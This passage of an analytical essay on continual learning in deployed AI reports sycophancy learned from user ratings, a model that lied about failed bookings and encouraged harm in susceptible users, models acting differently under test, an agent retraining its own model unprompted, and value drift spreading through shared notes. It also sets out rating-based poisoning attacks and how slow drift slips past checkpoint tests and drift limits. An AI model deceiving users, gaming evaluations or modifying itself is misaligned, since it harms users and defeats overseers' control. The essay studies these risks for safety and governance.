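| 20 | 98% | 52.4% |

At a strength of 20, the model has almost stopped mentioning the flaw. An A/B test would still show a modest improvement because users slightly prefer the new answers, so a good A/B result couldn't settle the question about GPT-4o.

The example also shows how changes that look harmless can sharply alter a model's behaviour. Suppose a separate reward for correctness is 0.30 higher for the honest answer than for praise. The total reward is then 0.10 higher for the honest answer, and at a strength of 20 the model praises the plan only 12% of the time. If another change to the training halves the weight of the correctness reward, the total is 0.05 higher for praise, and the model praises the plan 73% of the time.

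Picking the highest-scoring of several answers has a similar effect. If a reward model scores every flattering answer even slightly above every honest one, and both kinds are equally likely, the top-scoring of four answers will be flattering 94% of the time. Real scores overlap, so the effect is usually weaker. Training can also only strengthen a habit the model already has, so it would not amplify praise for flawed plans in a model that never gave any.

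Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing replies had a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common, and on the rest it made sycophancy rarer. Training harder on the reward therefore makes a model more honest where corrections score higher. In theory, the smallest sufficient fix is to subtract the scoring advantage of agreement from every answer that endorses a false claim. This requires a program that can reliably detect such answers, which is difficult when the endorsement is only implied.

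### How much people prefer agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compared how agreeable the winning and losing answers were in three collections of human comparisons. With ties counted as half, the winner was the more agreeable answer 55% of the time in HH-RLHF, where Anthropic's paid raters acted as users. The figure was 54% in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and 51% in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries.

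Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this weakens the simple claim that human feedback teaches flattery, because much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. That is a fair point about the averages, but when users made a wrong claim about a moral or personal matter, the preference for agreement was about 62% in Chatbot Arena, compared with 52% in HH-RLHF and 49% in Community Alignment.

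To explain this, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings are most biased when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because someone who holds a false belief will often prefer an answer that agrees with it. The Chatbot Arena result is consistent with this, though the three collections differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, the bias is a particular problem for deployment data, because ratings from live use nearly always come from the person who asked, whereas a developer can pay an independent person to rate curated answers.

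Curated rewards can also teach sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. A small Llama model trained on 20 such sets of instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the instructions rewarded the opposite quality. The effect is modest, and the researchers chose the qualities because they were likely to produce it.

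Freezing the weights doesn't remove the problem either. In a test at Meta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question, and inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI had also seen cases where ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened generally. The users and profiles in Meta's test were synthetic, so the figures measure how sensitive the models are to profiles, and the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

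### Models that manipulate a few users

A model can also learn to treat a few people badly and everyone else well, which is harder to notice than flattering everyone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in a live loop, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

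In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people who wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. In another, it tried to book travel with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. The other settings were advice on risky decisions and questions about politics. The starting model had behaved well almost everywhere, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking assistant claimed that bookings had succeeded, or asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The therapist encouraged people to do the harmful things they wanted to do.

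At first every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that experiment with only 2% of users open to manipulation. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and give the rest sensible advice. It identified the 2% even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, using other differences between the groups.

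The average approval rate would hide this. Suppose approval among the 2% rises from 20% to 90% because the model now tells them what they want to hear. Approval across all users then rises by 1.4 points, which a company would take as a sign that the update succeeded. Someone who read 100 random conversations would find about two from these users.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and showed none when 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety examples until they made up as much as 75% of the training data did little to reduce the harm but improved the benchmark scores. Using GPT-4o mini to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking instead. When the researchers let the trained therapist model write out its reasoning, it usually justified harmful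 advice as good for the user, so reading the reasoning wouldn't necessarily have exposed the problem.

The largest model that Williams and colleagues tested, with 27 billion weights, also became more harmful. However, all of the users were simulated, and the researchers had designed some of them to reward harm. Later work has begun to show how often real people do so.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for chats that could give users false beliefs or lead them to hand over personal judgements and decisions. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of chats that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users therefore reward answers that may harm them. Sharma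 and colleagues didn't find that Claude had learned to seek out such users, and the ratings alone can't show whether it had.

### False facts and insecure code

Some people will give dishonest ratings on purpose. *FDI* (2024) demonstrated an attack on code-writing models through programmers' feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user can damage a model with prompts and ratings alone, even though the model writes every answer that enters the training data.

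Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 rated answers, a tenth of them from the attacker. Given a true and a false statement about an invented animal, the model chose the false one 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a company that checked only for lost abilities would have missed the problem.

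Adding more honest ratings gave little protection. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, probably because the false ratings all push it in one direction, while most honest ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract them. If this holds at larger scales, a company can't rely on having many users to keep its model safe, since one person can submit 100 false ratings in an afternoon.

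The attack was much less effective when the model had to answer in its own words, and the model mostly went back to what it had known before. Even when half of 10,000 ratings came from the attacker, only 16% of the model's answers contained the falsehood. With a different training method, direct preference optimisation, the figure was 5% in the standard setup. Hillel and colleagues call this method's effects comparable to the main results, but the figures are far lower.

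Insecure code was the exception. After the attack, 60% of the programs the model wrote skipped a check that a server is genuine. The model could already write the code with or without the check, so the ratings only had to make the insecure version more likely, whereas a new fact has to displace what the model learned in pretraining. Both versions work equally well, and an ordinary user might never notice that the check is missing. The experiment didn't include the defences a large company might have, such as a limit on how much one account can influence training.

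### Lost refusals and wider misbehaviour

Even honest, harmless feedback can make a model less safe. In 2023 researchers found that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, benign datasets can weaken its safety training, including its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Chan's 2026 slides, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, cite this result as a warning about models that keep learning after release. The slides later describe a more drastic example, in which Jack Morris trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a small collection of web text and turned it back into something like a raw text predictor.

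This is a form of catastrophic forgetting. Very few everyday chats call for a refusal, so training on them does little to keep the model refusing when it should. Ratings may make this worse, because someone who wanted an answer is unlikely to reward a refusal. But Chan also considers forgetting less of a problem in large models, and in *Retaining by Doing*, RL preserved safety behaviour better than supervised training did. The risk is therefore probably highest for a developer that trains directly on the text of old conversations without mixing in safety examples.

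Harmful behaviour can also spread beyond the task in which a model learned it. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, it often appeared in other settings, such as another kind of booking or a different type of conversation. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a study of models that compete for audiences, describes earlier research in which models fine-tuned on narrow, unsafe data became harmful or deceptive in unrelated areas. A company that trains one shared model on feedback from many products therefore can't assume that a faulty reward in one product will affect only that product.

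### When users expose the failure

Cursor's engineers argue the opposite from their experience with Composer's reward hacks. They say real users object to behaviour that a simulator would keep rewarding. The GPT-4o episode partly supports them. OpenAI's own tests had missed the flattery, and the reaction of real users helped to expose it within two days. But OpenAI's staff had to interpret that reaction. The ratings in the A/B test had favoured the update, so an automatic loop that relied on them would have kept it.

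Users can correct a model only if they can see the harm. Many ChatGPT users recognised the flattery, but an airline's customers can't see its database to check whether an agent has done what they asked. In one of Kongsilp's simulated conversations, a customer asked an agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it warmly, and the system stored the conversation as a success with 99% confidence. A simulator gives better feedback in this case because its grader can check the database.

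The harm also has to come to light soon enough. Take a booking assistant that can either admit an error or claim that the booking went through, and count a thumbs-up as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1. Suppose that admitting the error earns −0.3 on average, and that a false confirmation earns +0.6 unless the user discovers and reports the lie, in which case it earns −1. If a share $f$ of users report it before the company trains on the conversation, training discourages the lie only when

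$$0.6(1-f)-f<-0.3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f>0.56$$

These numbers are invented, but they show that a few complaints may not be enough. Many travellers would discover the missing booking only at check-in, perhaps weeks after a loop that retrains every five hours had already rewarded the lie. A company that retrains every few months could wait for the complaints, as long as it can still match them to the conversations. Slower retraining is therefore safer for this kind of failure, although the data is older.

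Waiting to collect feedback doesn't help if the user never recognises the harm. Sharma and colleagues found people who had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives and regretted it almost at once, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Ratings were below average in cases like these. But people who had come to believe in conspiracies that Claude had validated mostly went on believing in them, and continued to rate the conversations well. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise models for people's well-being, describes families who read such exchanges afterwards and saw how supportive remarks had become evidence for a delusion, but these relatives weren't the ones rating the answers.

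Even users who notice a problem may not report it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed a chatbot's flattery, stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks. As these users stop conversing, the ratings of its conversations come increasingly from people who like being flattered.

Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do instead of what they say. A shopper may give up politely, but the missing purchase still shows the failure, and a returned product can reveal a mistake the customer didn't notice at first. This should work well for shopping and bookings, where failures eventually leave a record, but a false belief may never leave one.

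## Oversight of a model that keeps changing

When a government institute tests a frontier model for dangerous abilities, it tests one checkpoint, and its report is useful only if customers get the same one. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Fazl Barez, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes current practice as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and remarks that the freezing is easy to miss. If the model isn't frozen, a test from March might not describe the model people use in June.

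### How each route affects testing

Release-cycle retraining does little harm to oversight because each release is a new frozen checkpoint, which the developer can hold back until the tests are finished. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) leaves new releases out of its account of continual learning because a developer has to decide on each one. But if a company released a new model every week, outside testers who needed two weeks would always be reporting on a model that it had already replaced.

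When a model has memory but frozen weights, testers have seen the weights but not the notes it accumulates in use. In Meta's experiment, a one-paragraph profile was enough to make models agree with users more often when they shouldn't, and a working assistant may carry months of notes. A developer could test with invented notes, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), a post about AI agents that keep learning, argues that these would lack the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work.

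A rapid retraining loop changes the weights while the evaluators are still working. If Composer's five-hour cycle ran without a pause, the number of checkpoints in two weeks and in a year would be

$$\frac{14\times24}{5}\approx67\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{365\times24}{5}\approx1750$$

A two-week evaluation would therefore describe a model that was 67 versions out of date when the report came out. Evaluators who ran such evaluations back to back all year could examine 26 checkpoints, or 1.5% of the total.

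Per-session weight updates are the hardest to test, because users no longer share a model. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out that there would be at least as many models as users. Each would have its own drift, the accumulated difference between the model evaluators tested and the model in use.

### How a test result goes out of date

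Barez imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Some users are security researchers, and their legitimate discussions teach it how to exploit software flaws. Others, mostly developers with honest reasons for asking, complain when it refuses a request, so it learns to satisfy them by refusing less and less. CodeBot might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and behave more cautiously when it sees them.

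The evidence for these scenarios is uneven. The loss of refusals has the most support, since ordinary fine-tuning has weakened refusals in experiments, although those experiments didn't include the arguing users that Barez describes. Pacchiardi and colleagues collect other cases of training causing side effects. When one developer rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational style, its model began to mention goblins more often. That was harmless, but it shows that rewarding one trait can change another that nobody was monitoring. However, the developer chose that reward, so the case is weak evidence of how often live use would cause similar side effects.

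Logically, an evaluation can become outdated once a model's weights change, but none of this evidence shows how quickly that happens. A model that has learned a few thousand programmers' habits may be just as safe as before.

Continual learning could also undo the precaution some developers take of filtering dangerous material, such as instructions for weapons, out of the pretraining data. A user can still give such material to a frozen model, but only as much as it can take in during one session. A model that keeps learning could absorb it piece by piece. The post on continual learning notes that an attacker could spread the pieces over many conversations, making them harder to detect than in a fine-tuning service, where a filter checks the whole dataset at once.

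### Changes in goals

Before release, a developer can remove practice tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour, but after release, the model trains on whatever work people give it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to people whose jobs change them. Someone who bills by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and someone in sales may get better at manipulation. In one experiment the post cites, researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it, so getting better at the job also meant getting better at concealment.

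The evidence for this argument is fairly good. In both the withdrawn GPT-4o update and the experiments by Williams and colleagues, models learned from user rewards to please people at those people's expense. It is still uncertain whether such habits would grow into general goals or stay limited to the tasks where the models learned them.

The post's argument about reflection is much more speculative. An agent whose values conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, may rank one above the other. It may also replace several values with one simpler value that seems to explain them, which the researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization. Ngo's example is a person who begins with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring mainly about total welfare. The result might be more concern for animals or something almost everyone would find atrocious.

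A new belief about the world can also change values. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity consists only of psychological continuity, and inferred that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future while ignoring other people's. An AI that valued conscious welfare and then decided that consciousness was an illusion would face a similar question about what to value, and its developer couldn't predict the answer.

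The post cites no experiment in which an agent's goals changed this way during deployment, and its authors acknowledge that several other researchers disagree with them. An agent can question whether a step is worthwhile without questioning whether to follow its instructions. Good training before release may also produce values that an agent keeps after reflecting on them. But part of the argument is already true, because an agent with a notes file can save its conclusions for next time, whereas a frozen model without memory loses them when the chat ends.

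If many agents share the file, one agent's conclusion can reach all the others. The post calls this memetic spread and cites Alex Mallen's argument that some values would spread better than others. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to write notes that make later agents want the same thing, while an agent that only wants to fix the code in front of it has no such reason. The closest real cases are chatbot personas that persuaded users to post "seed prompts" online, which other people then used to produce the same persona. Because people did the copying, these cases are only weak evidence about agents that share a memory directly.

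### Testing every checkpoint

Developers can run automatic tests before each release, as Cursor already does with Composer. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests, detecting a rise to 2% takes about 2,300 test prompts per version, by the sample-size formula used earlier for Cursor's sessions. That many prompts is easy to run every five hours.

A slow change is much easier to miss. Suppose each update raises the rate at which the model answers dangerous requests by 0.01 percentage points. Detecting one such step would take about 16 million prompts, so every checkpoint would look as good as the one before it. After a year the rate would be 18.5%. Comparing each checkpoint with the version that outside evaluators tested, rather than with the previous checkpoint, solves most of this problem. After 67 updates the rate would be 1.67%, and detecting the difference would take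 only about 4,600 prompts.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each checkpoint's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,750 checkpoints a year would produce about 88, or one every four days. Engineers who investigate that many may start to ignore them. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real problems.

Personal weights would make it impractical to test every version. If a million users each had an add-on that changed once a day, testing each new version on 2,300 prompts would take 2.3 billion prompts a day. That is nearly as many as OpenMined reported for all ChatGPT users.

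The tests must stay out of the training data. Barez warns that a model which learns from being tested may learn to pass tests instead of to be safe. The simplest precaution is to switch learning off during a test, as Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend.

### Limits on drift

Barez also suggests a legal limit on how far a deployed model may move from its tested state, with an automatic new evaluation when it goes too far. One way to measure the distance is to take $n$ fixed prompts $x_j$ and average the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current model's answers and the tested model's:

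$$D=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{now}}(\cdot\mid x_j)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{tested}}(\cdot\mid x_j)\big)$$

An average like this can be badly misleading. Suppose the model used to refuse dangerous requests 99% of the time and now refuses half of them. On those prompts the divergence between refusing and complying is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}\approx1.61$$

If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, this adds only 0.00016 to $D$. A harmless change, such as starting 40% of answers with "Sure" instead of 20%, adds about 0.10, some 650 times as much. A limit loose enough to allow the harmless change would also allow the dangerous one. Developers would need a separate limit for each kind of dangerous request, and they can set limits only for the kinds they have thought of.

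Another proposal is to monitor the network's internal features. If researchers knew, say, the 50 features that make a model refuse, they could check that these still worked after every update, and might catch damage before the model's behaviour changed. Barez acknowledges that current methods describe a fixed network and that researchers have no mature way to follow features through many updates. A related proposal is to freeze the parts of a model that keep it safe and let the rest learn, but a developer can't simply lock those parts, because they share weights with the model's other abilities.

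### Logs, rollback and readable notes

Drift limits help a developer notice a change. To trace and undo it, the developer needs a log of what went into each update and a saved copy of each checkpoint. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, a year of five-hour checkpoints takes up about 3.5 petabytes, a manageable amount for a frontier company. If a fault appeared during the year and stayed, engineers could find the first checkpoint with the fault in about 11 tests by halving the range each time. The log would then show which conversations went into that update. Storing the conversations themselves conflicts with users' rights to have them deleted, so a developer might keep only summaries, which would make the cause harder to find.

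Rollback works best when the fault is sudden and somebody notices it quickly, as with GPT-4o. It discards everything useful the model learned after the restored checkpoint. If the fault built up gradually, no single checkpoint separates the good versions from the bad ones, and the company has to decide how much learning to give up.

Developers also need to control who can start an update. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent on a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the open model that powered it, though it had not been instructed to.

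Keeping lessons in readable notes avoids much of this. An engineer can delete a harmful note, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. A filter can check both what the agent read and what it decided to keep. However, a harmful note can look harmless. "This customer dislikes long warnings" is a reasonable note, but it might lead the agent to leave out a warning that matters. Notes are also easier to copy than weights, so an agent that tried to spread its personality would need only a few text files.

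The post on continual learning favors notes and suggests they may be enough for most jobs. It also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that an AI couldn't invent one new field after another while keeping all that knowledge in its context. If Byrnes is right, companies will be most tempted to let a model's weights change freely when they use it for their own research, where outsiders have the least access.

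### What continual learning could do for safety

A developer that can update a model every few hours can also correct its mistakes that quickly. If users discovered on Monday that an assistant was giving dangerous medical advice, the developer could fix the weights by Tuesday through retraining. Today, companies often change the system prompt instead, which may be less robust. But updating this quickly leaves less time to test each correction, and methods that teach a model new skills during deployment may not be as good at teaching it to behave well.

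Monitors could also read any notes an agent keeps in plain language. A reader suggests in a comment under the post that what an agent chooses to remember may be harder to fake than what it tells a user. An honest agent with a record of its past work could also explain its decisions better. Today's reasoning models may lose the reasoning behind an earlier answer, so they can't always report why they did something, even if they are willing to.

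### Testing whole learning histories

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating how a system learns as well as what it is like at release. Before release, evaluators would put many copies through long simulated histories, some with ordinary users and some with attackers. At regular intervals, they would pause the learning and measure what each copy can do and tends to do. The results would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how often it develops them.

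A second program, a predictive monitor, would be trained on the same histories. It would take a deployed system's current state and next few inputs, then forecast how the system will behave afterwards. If the monitor predicted bad behavior or its forecast was very uncertain, the developer could pause learning or restore an earlier state before any harm occurred.

Pacchiardi and colleagues are frank about what could defeat this plan. One obstacle is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction fails, as in weather forecasting. Suppose two copies of a model start almost identical, with a difference of 0.001 on some scale, and the difference grows by 10% a session. It reaches 1 after

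$$\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 1.1}\approx73\ \text{sessions}$$

Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely would extend the forecast by only 24 sessions. If the update rule instead shrank the differences between copies by 10% a session, forecasts would stay reliable. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore recommend that developers look for update rules with this property, called contraction, and limit how much a system can learn before someone checks it.

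The other obstacle is that a system may settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour, and the simulations may never reach the bad ones. If evaluators run 1,000 simulated histories and all of them end well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. With a million users, that rate would mean 3,000 harmful assistants. The calculation also assumes that real users resemble simulated ones, but in Li and colleagues' data, simulated users gave much clearer feedback than real people did.

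Nobody yet knows how serious these obstacles are for actual language models. Pacchiardi and colleagues haven't built the full system they describe, but they argue that evaluators could start with today's assistants, which already learn through context and notes. That seems sensible, since those assistants are widely used and evaluators can run one through a few hundred simulated weeks without changing its weights.

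### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has rules for systems that keep learning, but they mostly concern "high-risk" uses such as hiring, education and medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. A later "substantial modification" legally makes it a new system that needs a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

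Under Recital 128 of the EU AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, automatic changes from learning after release don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and the assessment covered them. Article 15, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next. Recital 155 describes monitoring after sale as key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn.

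It is hard to decide which changes count as determined in advance. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, works through several cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), part of a series that its corporate members, including Microsoft and Apple, supported or contributed to. In one case, an employer retrains a hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications. The data is the same kind as before, but the tool's relative accuracy across demographic groups may change. Whether the retrained tool needs a new assessment depends on how broadly the first one was written, which gives companies a reason to write it broadly. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

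These rules fit general-purpose assistants poorly. A chatbot that its provider doesn't sell for a high-risk use has no conformity assessment, so there is no approved version to compare changes against. If a company turns the chatbot into a hiring tool, that company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess it. It would then be responsible for the product even though another company might change the underlying model every five hours.

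It is also unclear when a company may test a new version on users. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions". CERRE asks how this applies to A/B tests in existing products. The question matters for a rapid loop because each checkpoint is both a product and an experiment.

Most of this isn't yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026) postponed the Act's main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The law doesn't specify whether months of automatic learning would count as such a change. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope,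 definitions, AI literacy* reproduces part of the updated Act, dated 27 July 2026.

### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The United States has a more developed version of the same idea for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. Other changes may still need one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The FDA issued the final guidance on 18 August 2025. Such guidance isn't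 legally binding, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

This works well for a program with one job. A manufacturer could plan to retrain a program that reads X-rays on images from new scanners, and release the new version only if it still found enough tumours in a fixed set of images. The developer of a frontier assistant would have to predict what hundreds of millions of people will teach it. The developer could instead approve the learning method and set limits on the outcome, but would then depend on drift measures with the weaknesses described above.

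Even a planned change to one system can cause problems in another that relies on it. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates how risky an operation is and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm about a patient. The maker of the risk program retrains it, within its approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm program now receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may perform worse, although nobody has changed it. Many companies build products on frontier models, so frequent updates could cause this kind of failure widely.

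### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

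The law lets these large developers decide when a model has been modified enough to need a new report, but they must explain how they decide in a published safety framework. A company with a five-hour loop could compare each checkpoint with the one before it and never reach its own threshold, even if the model changed greatly over a year. A rule that compared each checkpoint with the last version reported to the public would prevent this. California's Department of Technology must make its first yearly recommendations on whether to update some of the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, but "substantially modified" isn't among the terms it has to review.

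Computing thresholds are a poor guide to this kind of change. SB 53 counts later training by the developer towards the $10^{26}$ total, which is sensible. But suppose a loop trains on 3 billion tokens per cycle and uses 100 billion weights for each token. At six operations per weight and token, a year of updates adds

$$6\times10^{11}\times3\times10^{9}\times1750\approx3\times10^{24}$$

operations, or about 3% of the threshold. A year of learning from users could change a model's behaviour a great deal and hardly affect the figure. Wilf-Townsend makes the broader point that measures of a model's capability taken during its original training become less reliable if it gains abilities in use.

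Other parts of SB 53 suit a changing model better because they don't depend on versions. A developer has to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries could matter a great deal if companies keep their most freely learning agents mostly in-house, which is plausible but uncertain according to the post on continual learning. Even so, a model with a new checkpoint every five hours would go through about 440 of them between summaries.

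### Liability when users change the model

Wilf-Townsend uses an example from insurance to illustrate the problem of liability. A developer trains a model not to discriminate by race. A software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent then uses the product for months. The model learns from this work and begins to discriminate illegally against clients, which the agent never intended. The agent's use caused the change, but the agent knows far less than the developer about how to prevent it. The software company might be liable instead, since it chose to bring a general model into a field with known risks.

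The companies that understand frontier models best currently also control what those models can do, which makes them the natural target for regulation. If models learned from users, some of that control would pass to people who understand the models less well. A developer that runs the model on its own servers would still decide whether the weights can change, how fast and within what limits, so there is a good case for holding it responsible for those choices. There is a much clearer case for holding users responsible if they deliberately train a model to break the law.

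The AI Act instead makes anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system its provider, with all of a provider's duties. That rule makes sense for a company that deliberately retrains a model, but it is less clear who has modified a model that updates itself after each conversation. Treating the insurance agent as the provider would be harsh.

Regulators may respond by monitoring individual copies, but Wilf-Townsend warns that this could seriously invade users' privacy, since a personal model's history is also a record of its owner's work. They could instead regulate how developers allow models to learn. Either approach is easier to enforce while the weights stay on the developer's servers. If the weights move to users' computers, the developer may no longer have the logs that would show where the discrimination began.

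## Forecasts by researchers, surveys and prediction markets

Researchers and bettors have made many predictions with specific dates about continual learning, but none of the best-known ones is directly about the share of a frontier model's training signal that will come from deployment. Most concern when AI will learn lastingly from new experience, which forecasters interpret very differently. Some may mean an assistant that keeps good notes, which involves no training on users, while others may mean one that is trained on users so that its weights change after every chat.

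### A survey of AI safety researchers

A 2026 survey of AI safety researchers accompanies *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* The organisers published the answers of nine respondents. Five gave their names: Nikola Jurkovic of the evaluation group METR, Alex Mallen and Anders Cairns Woodruff of Redwood Research, which studies threats from AI, and Ryan Faulkner and Evgenii Opryshko, doctoral students at the University of Toronto. The organisers call the survey fairly low-effort and say a better one would include more people and more established experts.

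The survey defined an effective continual learner as an agent that makes lasting updates during deployment, learns new abilities efficiently from them and doesn't badly forget old ones. Seven people estimated the chance that such agents would be widespread within three years. Five put it below 50%, including three who put it below 30%. Six people answered a question about the first transformative AI, meaning AI that could do most of the world's full-time jobs or the work that earns over half of the world's wages. Four thought it more likely than not that this AI would be a continual learner, including three who put the chance above 70%. The two sets of answers are compatible, since someone can expect both continual learning and transformative AI to take longer than three years.

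On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. There were also only seven respondents. If they had been drawn at random from all AI safety researchers, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the field that would answer "below 50%" would run from 29% to 96%. They weren't drawn at random, so even that range is too narrow.

The wording probably explains some of the spread. One person who gave 40% would have given about 65% if the question had asked for working prototypes instead of widespread use, because cost, reliability or security might keep prototypes from being widely used. Two others read the definition as requiring changes to the weights, which would exclude a model that writes skill files for itself. Another found the definition too loose to support a prediction. One suspected that continual learning was much closer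 than the organisers imagined, because agents inside AI companies may already share a lot through codebases and skill files.

One respondent suggested that continual learning might make further gains in capability depend on using AI widely across society, which would give companies a strong reason to train on live use. Another thought companies had held back from this because they can't know what users will write, and so can't control how the model will behave. If both are right, companies would want the data but hesitate to let it change the model's weights automatically.

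### A prediction market with strict rules

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events, and the price of a bet can serve as a rough probability. The most relevant bet is *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* LMArena ranks models by the votes of people who compare their answers. On 9 May 2026, the price was 57%.

For the answer to be yes, a model in LMArena's top ten must have a version, available to the public before 1 January 2028, that meets these conditions:

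- It stores new information in its weights and not just in text that it reads.
- The weights change automatically during a user's session or after it.
- The changes accumulate from one session to the next.

The market's creator, Samuel Knoche, added the last two conditions in January 2026 after finding that Google let customers train add-on weights for Gemini 2.5. Knoche asked traders whether it should count if Google let people train a new add-on every day on their recent conversations. After hearing from them, Knoche decided that it shouldn't, and ruled out any schedule slower than updates during or after sessions. Daily retraining of a shared model therefore wouldn't count, and Composer's five-hour loop probably wouldn't either, even if Composer ranked in the top ten. The method from Tandon and colleagues, which trains a model while it reads, wouldn't count because the model returns to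 its original weights for each new text.

The bet is therefore only about per-session weight updates. It is close to the third of the four claims about 2028, but its deadline is a year earlier and it covers any company with a top-ten model, while the claim covers only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The market price deserves little weight. It was 38% on 6 December 2025 and 36% eight days later, when only three people had traded. Stricter rules should have lowered it, but by May it had risen about 20 percentage points. Only 12 people had traded by then, and total trading was about 18,000 units of play money. One trader had earlier offered to bet 10,000 on "no" at 50%, so a single person could keep the price from rising above that level while the offer stood.

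The passage of time also matters. In May there were 602 days left, and on 5 December there are 392. No top-ten model is publicly known to have met the conditions in between. If traders in May thought the product was equally likely to arrive at any time, the same belief now implies a probability of

$$1-0.43^{392/602}\approx0.42$$

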